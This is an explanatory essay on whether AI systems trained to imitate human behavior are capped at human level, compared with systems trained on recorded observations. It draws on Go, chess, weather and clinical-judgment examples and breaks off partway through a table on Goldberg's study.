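# Human behavior or recorded observations: which training data a human-level ceiling applies to

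## The ceiling argument and the two kinds of data

Most machine-learning systems learn from pairs. Each pair has an input, such as a chess position, a chest scan or this evening's air pressure, and a target (also called a label), which is the output the system should learn to predict for that input. Training adjusts the system's internal settings until its predictions come close to the targets, so what the system can do depends on where the targets came from. Some targets are human behavioral data, which record how people acted or judged, such as a chess master's move or a radiologist's diagnosis. Others are recorded observations, such as a logged temperature or the output of a computer program. Processes in the world determined these values, and an instrument, an experimenter or a clerk recorded them.

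Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what people did in the same situation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. Some prominent researchers argue that a system trained this way cannot perform much better than the people it learned from. This claimed limit, called the human-level cap, plainly concerns imitation, but it is much less clear whether it also applies to training on recorded observations.

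### The case against human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI needs a new source of data because human data is approaching its limit. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. Their argument combines several claims.

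"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes two claims about human data. The first is that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but on its own "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics and tasks. Because the claim is hedged with "likely" and covers "many" tasks rather than all, a single superhuman imitator in one field would not refute it. The second is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. More text would relieve that shortage but would not remove a limit built into the text.

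Developers often improve a language model by having people score its answers and rewarding the model for high scores. An expert might approve a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, so the score measures the expert's opinion rather than the advice's effect on anyone's health. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and say that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. In their example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it supplies a prejudgement. Human feedback can therefore be either kind, depending on whether people give it before or after observing the result.

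The last claim is that existing human data cannot contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. Silver and Sutton write that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles based on the results.

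The proposed remedy is experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. This data improves as the agent improves, whereas any fixed method for producing artificial examples soon falls behind. AlphaProof, a program for formal mathematics, began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outside mathematics, the reward could come from measurements such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a simulated material.

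Silver and Sutton divide the field's history into an era of simulation, an era of human data and an era of experience. A century of temperature readings fits none of these, because nobody simulated the readings, they are not human behavior in any useful sense, and no artificial agent gathered them by acting. Silver and Sutton call for grounding agents in real-world data and describe a possible scientific agent that analyzes observations over a long period, but the observations are always part of an agent's own stream of activity. They do not examine passive training on records of the world as an option alongside human data and experience, and they mention neither AlphaFold, which learned from measured protein structures, nor the weather models that learned from atmospheric archives.

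Sutton's vocabulary helps to explain the omission. His lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, define experience as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. The definition excludes supervised learning, where someone gives the learner finished targets, because it relies on "special training data". This classification puts an archive of thermometer readings in the same category as a set of radiologists' diagnoses, because it depends only on whether the learner took part, regardless of who or what set the target.

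Whether a program's training targets come from humans and whether it learns through interaction are independent questions. A program that predicts chess masters' moves from old games has human targets and no interaction. A chatbot that tries out answers and receives ratings has human targets with interaction. AlphaProof also interacts, but a proving system checks whether its proofs succeed. A model trained on the thermometer archive has targets from the world and no interaction. The ceiling argument applies to the chess program and the chatbot but not to the thermometer model, and AlphaProof illustrates the remedy.

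### What perfect prediction would give

Let x be a situation, meaning everything the system receives as input. Let h be the answer a person gives when facing x, and let y be the outcome that occurs. The situation does not fully determine h or y, so each has a probability distribution. Imitation learning estimates p(h|x), the probability of each human answer given the situation, while training on recorded observations estimates p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the situation. The two can use the same inputs, network and training algorithm and differ only in their targets.

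Suppose the task is to forecast tomorrow's noon temperature from tonight's conditions, x. Let T(x) be the true expected temperature, the average over all days that follow an evening with those conditions. The actual temperature varies around T(x) because of factors that can't be predicted from x. This variation adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, so we can leave it out when comparing forecasters and measure their errors from T(x).

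Now take a group of forecasters who share a habit of guessing 2 degrees too warm. Each also makes errors of their own, which differ from person to person, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Forecaster number i then says

h_i = T(x) + 2 + e_i

where the 2 is the shared error, a mistake that most of the people make in the same direction, and e_i is the individual noise. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between answer and truth. It splits neatly into the squared bias plus the variance of the noise, so each forecaster scores 2² + 3² = 13.

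Averaging reduces part of this error. If n forecasters make independent errors, their averaged answer has a mean squared error of 4 + 9/n. The error is 5 with nine forecasters and 4.1 with ninety, and it never falls below 4. A model that learns from many of their forecasts to give the average answer also ends up with an error of 4, even though none of the forecasters it learned from had an error below 13.

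A model that mimics people perfectly, by drawing its reply at random from p(h|x), reproduces their noise along with their bias and scores 13, the same as the people it imitates. It improves on that score if it gives the center of the distribution instead.

If the model is trained on readings from an unbiased thermometer instead of the forecasters' answers, its error approaches 0 as the days accumulate. If the thermometer reads 0.5 degrees too high, the model learns T(x) + 0.5 and its error approaches 0.25. Measurement error, the gap between a recorded value and the true one, behaves like human error. The random part averages out with enough readings, and the systematic part stays. A model trained on readings from a thermometer on a sunny wall that read 3 degrees too high would have an error of 9, worse than the model that copied the forecasters' average. Instrument readings are better training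 data than people's answers only when the instrument has a smaller systematic error, and someone has to check that it does.

In this example, the error that forecasters share limits imitation, rather than the skill of the individual forecaster. A model of many people's answers can be more accurate than every one of them if their errors are independent, but extra human data does not correct the errors they share.

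Both models also need training data from evenings like x. An archive that covers only summers gives little guidance about January, whether it holds thermometer readings or forecasters' predictions. This is a coverage limit, which depends on the situations the data contain. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a system that copies experts step by step lacks guidance in situations its data never included. This is a particular problem for copied behavior because one poor step can lead to a situation even less like those in the data, where the next step is likely to be worse. Records of the world have a different kind of gap. For example, a fruit grower's log shows how cold the orchard became on nights when the grower lit no heaters, but it cannot directly show what the heaters would have done.

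### How far imitation can exceed the people imitated

Cunningham's main question is whether an imitator can outdo the people it imitates, and coverage is a side issue. He describes five ways it could. The simplest is averaging out noise. Another is specialization. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will tend to answer a question about water like a hydrologist and a question about insects like an entomologist. A model may also combine what different people know, or start from better assumptions about the patterns to expect in data. Finally, it may use tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgments without being able to state it.

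His algebraic example of combining knowledge can be illustrated with numbers. Let three unknown quantities a, b and c equal 5, 2 and 1. Ann has observed that a + b + c = 8 and a − b + c = 4, so she can work out that b = 2 and a + c = 6, but she can't find a or c separately. Bob has observed that a + b + c = 8 and a + b − c = 6, so he can work out that c = 1 and a + b = 7. Neither can determine a − b − c. A model that receives both sets of observations can solve for all three quantities and answer 2.

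The imitator in this example does exceed every person in its data, but Ann and Bob wrote down only what they had observed, which gave the model, in Cunningham's phrase, "a window directly to the world". Although people wrote the targets, the targets were still recorded observations. If Ann and Bob had instead written down their best guesses at every possible question, Cunningham conjectures, the model would learn an average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than Ann on the questions she had investigated, and worse than Bob on his. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that pooling is most powerful when the people in the data report what they have observed.

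Tacit knowledge works differently, because people can often recognize good work that they could not have produced. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize text using people's evaluations of summaries, and evaluators preferred the results to human-written summaries 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may have had different goals from the evaluators. Even if the result is taken at face value, human evaluators still decided which summaries were better, so the ceiling that Silver and Sutton attribute to ratings remains, set by the evaluators' judgment rather than the writers' ability.

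In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence that imitation had produced superhuman performance, partly because many tests use human labels as the correct answers. If the majority opinion of human raters defines the right answer, a system that detects something all the raters missed loses a point.

"Superhuman" generally means more accurate or more successful than people on a stated task, but the word is vague unless we specify which people. Cunningham distinguishes four grades. Here a is the correct answer to a question, â_i is the answer of person i out of m people, and E is the average over all questions. A system reaches a grade if its mean squared error is no larger than the quantity in the second column below. The third column gives each quantity for ten of the forecasters above, assuming that their noise follows a bell curve.

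| Grade and human comparison | Error to match or beat | Ten forecasters | Model of their average answer (error 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: the average person | (1/m) Σ E[(a − â_i)²] | 13 | passes |
| Medium: the averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σ â_i)²] | 4.9 | passes |
| Strong: the best person | min_i E[(a − â_i)²] | 13 | passes |
| Super-strong: the best person on each question | E[min_i (a − â_i)²] | about 0.3 | fails |

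Either the medium or the strong grade can be the harder one to meet. In this example, the averaged answer is much harder to beat than the best person because the forecasters are all equally good. If one of them had no bias and a noise of only 1 degree, the best person's error would fall to 1. The best person would then be harder to beat than the averaged answer, and the imitator would fail to do so.

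The two kinds of data give different results at the super-strong grade. A model trained on the unbiased thermometer passes, and one trained on the thermometer that reads half a degree high narrowly passes too. But the standard is peculiar when answers are noisy. With a hundred forecasters, the comparison figure drops below 0.01 and the model with the half-degree error fails, because on any given day someone predicts almost exactly the right temperature by luck, though nobody could have known the evening before who it would be. The grade makes more sense when people's answers differ because of what they know, as Ann's and Bob's do, than when they differ by chance.

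### The dispute in 2026

Silver restated his view of language models in a WIRED interview in April 2026, according to the essay *The Shape of the Ask*. Sutton has more recently criticized synthetic data, the industry's main substitute for human text. These are training examples that a program generates, often another language model. In an August 2026 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the turn to synthetic data "just a big mistake". Javed, his former student and now his co-founder at Oak Lab, made much of the supporting argument.

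Javed's objection is that somebody must decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that developers could judge this from their own measurements of training progress. Javed answered with the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. He said that a company would need experts who understood the problem to produce suitable examples, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them. Huang also raised self-driving cars, many of which learn largely in simulation. Javed said that engineers built those simulators, and he expected that the engineers had repeatedly corrected them when the cars drove on real roads. He does not object to simulators, provided that agents build and correct their own.

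Sutton objects that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world. He holds what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. A simulation leaves out the wear in a robot's motors, and it cannot reproduce what is going on in another person's mind.

The Next Web (2026), in *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...*, collected the evidence on both sides. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when the two accumulate together. Developers still use synthetic data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words). The Next Web also notes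 that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

Some of these objections apply to recorded observations more than others. A simulator contains what its programmers put in, so where they were wrong, all the examples it generates share the same error. A real robot's log reflects the wear in its motors even if nobody thought of it, so Sutton's point about the size of the world is a reason to prefer records to simulations. The same point also counts against records, because a finite archive can't cover all of the world. Javed's bottleneck is smaller for records but remains, because people still decide where to put the thermometer, even though they don't control its readings. An archive can't help the echo-guided drone, because nobody has recorded the flights it would need to learn from.

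In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) take up the wider question of how AI might progress from artificial general intelligence, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, to artificial superintelligence. Their standard for superintelligence is far above any of Cunningham's four grades. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, across virtually all domains. They say that reaching this level "will likely require transcending human-generated data limits". They are referring to the quantity of data, because high-quality text may run out within the decade. The solutions they consider are mostly simulation, synthetic data and learning by interaction.

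The human-level cap itself appears elsewhere in their report as the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on the products of human thought cannot get beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but containing only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They treat the hypothesis as an open question, and suggest that a system able to overcome the barrier would have to form new concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the physical world. An archive of measurements supplies the raw data but no chance to run a test. Genewein and colleagues note that observing others can be insufficient, for causal reasons, when a system must learn to make decisions, and the fruit grower's log has the same defect.

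Current language models cannot settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues list, among other AI achievements, a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. That proof was not in any human text. But over the preceding year, the later stages of leading models' training, often built on synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks, had begun to match and overtake the initial training on text in the computing power they used. A new theorem from such a model is therefore weak evidence of what imitation alone can do, and systems trained on one clear kind of target are more informative.

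### Four questions for any trained system

Which kind of data a model is trained on depends on what produced the specific target it learns to predict. The same archive can hold both kinds. A hospital's files contain the doctor's diagnosis, which is human behavior, and the laboratory's result, which is a recorded observation, and a model can learn to predict either. We also have to trace the target back to its source. Ann wrote the numbers in her notebook by hand, but they are still recorded observations.

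A model that perfectly predicted people's answers would give what people would say, including the errors they share, while one that perfectly predicted measurements would give what the instrument would show, including any systematic measurement error. Real systems fall short of perfect prediction, often because their training data doesn't cover enough cases. When a system falls short for that reason, its performance isn't evidence of where the ceiling is.

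The meaning of a claim that a model beats humans depends on which humans it was compared with and who decided the correct answers in the test. Beating the average practitioner, the averaged opinion of a panel, and the best living specialist are separate achievements. In some fields, the model is compared with an earlier computer method instead of a person.

Interacting with an opponent, a simulator, a proof checker or a human rater can give a system information that the original data lacked. If a system surpassed people using only a fixed archive, interaction was unnecessary for that task. If it also had one of these other sources, its performance cannot be attributed to the archive alone.

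## Go and chess: learning from human moves

If a human-level cap exists anywhere, it should appear in programs that copy people's moves in board games. Players have ratings, so we can compare a program with the people it copied. This section uses Elo ratings or similar ones, in which only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% of the game points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

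### AlphaGo's human-move network

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained its first network on about 28 million positions from 160,000 games played on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, which are high amateur ranks. For each position, training made the move that the person had played more probable. In positions that the network had not seen, its most probable move matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

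Without looking ahead, this network had a rating of 1517. In the same tournament, two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on KGS were rated 1929 and 1888. One amateur rank is roughly 230 points, so the network played one or two ranks below the weakest people in its data. A likely reason is that, as Cunningham describes, copied behavior tends to drift into unfamiliar situations.

Two additions took AlphaGo past this level, and both added information that the human games lacked. One was search, in which the program plays out continuations on an internal board and applies the rules to see who wins. A version with search and the human-move network, but no network trained by self-play, was rated 2416. The other addition was self-play. The researchers had a copy of the network play against its own earlier versions and made the moves from won games more probable. This copy won more than 80%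 of its games against the original, with neither using search. The full program, rated 2890 on one machine, also had a network trained on self-play games to estimate the winner. A larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

The human games also provided a training target that was not a human choice, the winner of each game. When Silver and colleagues trained a network to predict the winner from a position, it memorized the games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the millions of positions had only 160,000 separate results. The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. With 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Recorded outcomes therefore helped only when there were enough separate games to learn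 from.

### One network design, two sources of targets

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and played against itself. Before each move it ran a search, and its network learned to predict the move the search favored and the eventual winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

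To test imitation more directly, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on the KGS games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). They then compared the two networks on games between professionals that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
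| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Games against each other | lost | won, within 24 hours of training |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but it was the weaker player. The self-play network was better at predicting which professional would win, even though it had not trained on any human games. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of the professional moves, still fewer than the human-trained network.

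Silver and colleagues write that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Their experiment is consistent with that but does not show where the ceiling is, because the imitating network had copied amateurs, while the self-play network kept getting new positions and search-improved targets. Starting with human data did not limit AlphaGo Master to human level. It trained on human games, continued with self-play, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. It later lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but the human games may not explain the loss, because Master also used hand-designed features.

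In *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that AlphaGo's victories only suggested that a system could far exceed its training data, because AlphaGo might have won by applying human-level skill more consistently than people do. They regard AlphaGo Zero as the answer to that objection. They add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings during training, reinforces whatever works, wherever it came from.

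However, what counts as working depends on the training target. Self-play makes a strong move that no person would play more probable because it leads to more wins, while imitation makes the same move less probable because it doesn't match the data. The argument therefore covers the parts of AlphaGo that learned from winning, but leaves open what a pure imitator can do. Human-level skill applied more consistently, a possibility Yudkowsky and Soares set aside, turned out to be a good description of how an imitator can win at chess.

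### Chess networks that beat the players they copied

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess networks only on human games and tested whether they could outplay everyone in the data. The games were played on Lichess, a free chess server, from January to October 2023. One network learned only from players rated below 1000, another from those below 1300, and a third from those below 1500. Each had 50 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small for a modern language model.

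The networks, called ChessFormers, treated a game as a string of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and learned to predict the next character. They received no board, no rules and no player ratings. To measure their strength, Zhang and colleagues had each one play Stockfish, a leading chess engine that chooses moves by search, for 100 games at each of three levels. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

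The networks trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 should score more than 90% against one rated 1000, so the margin over the weaker group was large. The network trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass those players. These margins are approximate because the players' ratings came from games against people, while the networks' ratings came from games against an engine that Zhang and colleagues had calibrated using other programs.

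The gains appeared only at a low sampling temperature. A network of this kind gives a probability to every possible continuation, and temperature, written τ, controls how those probabilities turn into a choice. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 1 they stay as they are. At τ = 0.5 they become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At τ = 0.001, the setting at which the two networks reached 1500, the most likely move wins practically every time. (The ChessFormers chose characters rather than whole moves, so in their case this is a close approximation.)

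Zhang and colleagues then used Stockfish to judge positions from 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players. The network's moves matched Stockfish's first choice 22.6% of the time at τ = 1 and 29.6% at τ = 0.001. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions and more than 5 points in a few. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, with different players blundering in different places.

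### Why a faithful copy cannot win and a vote can

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator cannot beat the best player in its data if it samples exactly as the players do. Suppose there are k players, and let f_i(y|x) be the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a network that fits the data perfectly learns the average of the players:

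f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Let R(f) be the average reward from playing according to f, such as the share of positions in which f yields the best move. The reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards of its parts, so

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i)

This is Proposition 1 of the paper. Sampling from the mixture is the same as picking a player at random before every move, so the result is an average score, which cannot be higher than the best player's score.

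Lowering the temperature avoids this limit because it changes the mixture. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the move with the most support across the players, much as in a vote. Under Proposition 2, the network beats the best player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would beat that player by always choosing the most likely move.

Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time. When they miss it, one leaves a knight undefended, another pushes a pawn too early, and the third moves the king into danger. When their moves are pooled equally, the best move has a probability of 60% and each blunder has 13.3%. A network that samples from this mixture finds the best move 60% of the time, like the players, while one that always picks the most likely move finds it every time.

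This works much better than asking the three players to vote once. If each names one move, at least two of them name the best move only 64.8% of the time. The network has learned their habits over many games, which averages out the chance in any single choice. This takes a lot of data, and because almost every position after about move 15 is new, the network must also generalize by pooling evidence from similar positions.

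The best move can be the most likely one in a mixture of players even if each player usually misses it. If two players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise each play a single wrong move, different from the other's, an equal mixture of the two gives the best move 40% and each wrong move 30%.

Now suppose that all three players are tempted by the same bad capture. Each plays it 60% of the time and finds the best move 40% of the time. The mixture has the same proportions, so a network that samples from it plays the best move 40% of the time. A network that always takes the most likely move plays the bad capture every time and does worse than any of the players. As with the forecasters' shared bias, more data from the same people would not help.

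A real game contains both kinds of position. If a share s of positions are ones where everyone favors the same mistake, each player finds the best move in a fraction 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s of all positions. The voting network finds it in a fraction 1 − s, which is its ceiling. When s is 20%, the players score 56% and the network 80%. When s is 70%, the players score 46% and the network 30%. The network does better than the players as long as s is below one half.

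Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the third ChessFormer similarly. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 with noise added to their moves, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy player rated 2000. To test this, they took a million games from each dataset and measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied most in the dataset of players rated below 1000 and least in the dataset of players rated below 1500, as they should if the explanation is correct. But the measure covers mostly openings and common endgames, and moves also vary less when more players find the right one.

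Size alone probably did not stop the ChessFormers from getting much beyond 1500 when playing without a board. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) gave the three ChessFormers further training on grandmasters' games. They did the same with another network of 50 million parameters, which had learned from Lichess games without any rating limit, and it produced clearly stronger players than the ChessFormers did.

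Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is different from inventing something. They found no evidence that a low temperature leads to solutions a human expert could not have devised. In the worked examples, the network only selects moves that people in the data already play often.

### Other ways past the people imitated

Voting is one of several ways an imitator might outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. These correspond closely to Cunningham's noise, specialization and interpolation. The taxonomy omits his other two mechanisms, better starting assumptions and tacit knowledge.

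Abreu and colleagues tested their three routes with simulated experts who wrote short texts about invented people and places. Because the facts were fictional, a language model could learn them only from the experts' texts. In the denoising test, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled answers at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

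Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 70% on an even mixture of questions. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a model that samples faithfully from their answers scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. Selection lets the model beat both people without lowering the temperature. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which applies only when every person is equally likely to answer every question.

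For two people a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of success requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_x(f_a) is the quality of a's answer to question x and g(a|x) is the probability that a is the one who answers it. In other words, people must tend to answer more often where they are more accurate. In the experiment, experts who each knew only 1% of the facts could together produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mainly about what they knew. The condition fails for some real subjects. Cunningham mentions conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write most may be the least accurate, so that an imitator does worse than an average person.

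Generalization is harder. One expert might know the town where a composer was born, and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither could say which river runs through the composer's birthplace. On questions like this, where no expert knew both facts, simple shortcuts achieved 20% accuracy. A model trained on 80,000 examples that each combined facts known to a single expert achieved 34%, and more varied wording raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60%. Writing out that step splits the question into two that individual experts could answer, so the task becomes one of selection again.

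Cunningham illustrates better starting assumptions with the position of Venus. Suppose a model has trained on centuries of astronomical records containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be in June, the model should answer as an astronomer would. If the user instead asks it to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue the records, and its prediction may follow the unnoticed cycle. In that case the model surpasses people by predicting a recorded observation, so this route depends on the human text containing records of the world.

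The table combines the two accounts.

| Route | What the model does | What the data must contain | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Gives the most common or average answer | Many answers to similar questions, with differing errors | Most people make the same mistake |
| Selection | Answers as the people who usually address the question do | People who answer more often where they are more accurate | The least accurate people write the most |
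| Generalization | Combines facts known to different people | Facts with a common structure, and examples of combining them | The model memorizes the facts separately |
| Better starting assumptions | Finds a pattern that people missed | Records in which the pattern is still visible | People record their theory instead of what they saw |
| Tacit knowledge | Learns people's judgments, then searches for what they would rate highest | Many judgments of finished work | People cannot recognize better work |

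Chess moves are best suited to denoising. They may also allow some selection, since players tend to steer toward openings they know. But a move records only the player's decision, not what would have happened after the alternatives, so a strong reply that nobody considered does not appear in the data.

### Copying stronger players

The ChessFormers surpassed weak players, but imitators that surpass strong players are much harder to find. Frisoni and colleagues point out that voting suppresses rare good moves along with rare blunders. If only one grandmaster in ten would find a winning sacrifice, voting favors a safer move.

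As an alternative, they trained a separate copy of a chess network on the games of each of ten leading grandmasters, whose average rating was 2817. Each copy was trained on between about 1,200 and 11,000 games. They then combined the five strongest copies and added a component that selects which of them to use based on the position. The combined model beat the individual copies and comparison networks trained on many players' pooled games.

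All of these networks were still far weaker than the people they copied. The individual copies scored at most around 60% of the points against Stockfish at its weakest setting, which a grandmaster would beat almost every time. They scored this low partly because a single illegal move lost the game. The grandmasters' skill was not what limited networks this weak, so the experiment does not show whether a better imitator would stop at grandmaster level.

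Other recent work surpasses the demonstrator by adding interaction. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) compares several methods on six Atari games. A method that rewards only resemblance to the demonstrator averaged 37% of the demonstrator's score and surpassed it in one game. A method that also encourages the program to explore averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score and surpassed it in all six. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limit to many imitation methods' assumption that the expert already acts optimally. Its method also combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Both results support the remedy that Silver and Sutton recommend, but neither shows how well a program can perform by learning only from a fixed collection of human examples.

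### Changing the target and keeping the positions

Another way to go beyond human moves, without self-play by the network being trained, is to keep the positions from human games and replace the targets. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million Lichess games and discarded the players' decisions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion targets and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

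The network learned to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move in a given position. To play, it makes a prediction for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest one, without examining any later positions. When the network gave all of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, the researchers played Stockfish's choice instead, because the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

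The largest network, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The smallest, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 against other programs, compared with about 1500 for the much larger ChessFormers. The two projects differ in other ways, since Ruoss and colleagues' networks received the board directly and trained on positions from players of all levels. Still, the smaller network's large lead suggests that better targets matter a great deal.

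The amount of training data per position also matters. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to imitate an engine instead of a person, by predicting only Stockfish's best move. It solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while a network of the same size that predicted the value of every move solved 83.3%. Further tests indicated that most of this difference came from the quantity of data, because a position has one best move but around 30 legal moves to evaluate.

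*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a later chess network trained in the same way on targets from the newer Stockfish 17. Self-play can also produce a strong network that chooses moves directly, without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaGo Zero's approach. That network plays at grandmaster level and won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100. Leela's targets came from search during self-play, whereas Ruoss and colleagues obtained theirs from a finished engine.

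That engine, Stockfish, was stronger than the network it trained. Against other programs, Stockfish was rated 2713 and the network 2299. The network's rating against people was higher, at 2895, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, people resign lost positions that programs play on, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. On the same puzzles, Stockfish solved 99.8% and the network 95.4%.

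Stockfish's estimates count as recorded observations, because a program produced them by applying the rules of chess to millions of possible continuations. They measure a position's true value, which is its result under perfect play, but a 50-millisecond search only approximates that value, and its errors may be systematic. Ruoss and colleagues say that their method is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning the engine that supplies the targets. Training on Stockfish's estimates instead of the players' moves raised the limit far above the level of most human play, but the limit still depends on the accuracy of Stockfish's brief searches.

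## Bail decisions and medical scans: human judgment or outcome as the target

Professional predictions allow a closer comparison than chess does because one file can supply two training targets, the human judgment and the outcome. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant will do, and the court later records what the defendant did. Hospital files can similarly contain a doctor's reading of a scan and what later happened to the patient. If two models are trained on the same files and differ only in the target, the target explains the difference in their performance.

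### A formula that copies a clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked how to improve expert predictions when nobody has good records of outcomes. For example, a psychologist who takes calls at a suicide prevention center only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and using it to make the predictions. Later researchers called this bootstrapping because the expert's judgments improve without any new information about the world.

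Goldberg tested the idea on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each had completed the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire that yields 11 scores, and each had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only the scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that person's ratings. He then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses. In the table, a correlation of 0 means a prediction has no linear relationship to the diagnosis, and 1 means a perfect match.

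| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula copying a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
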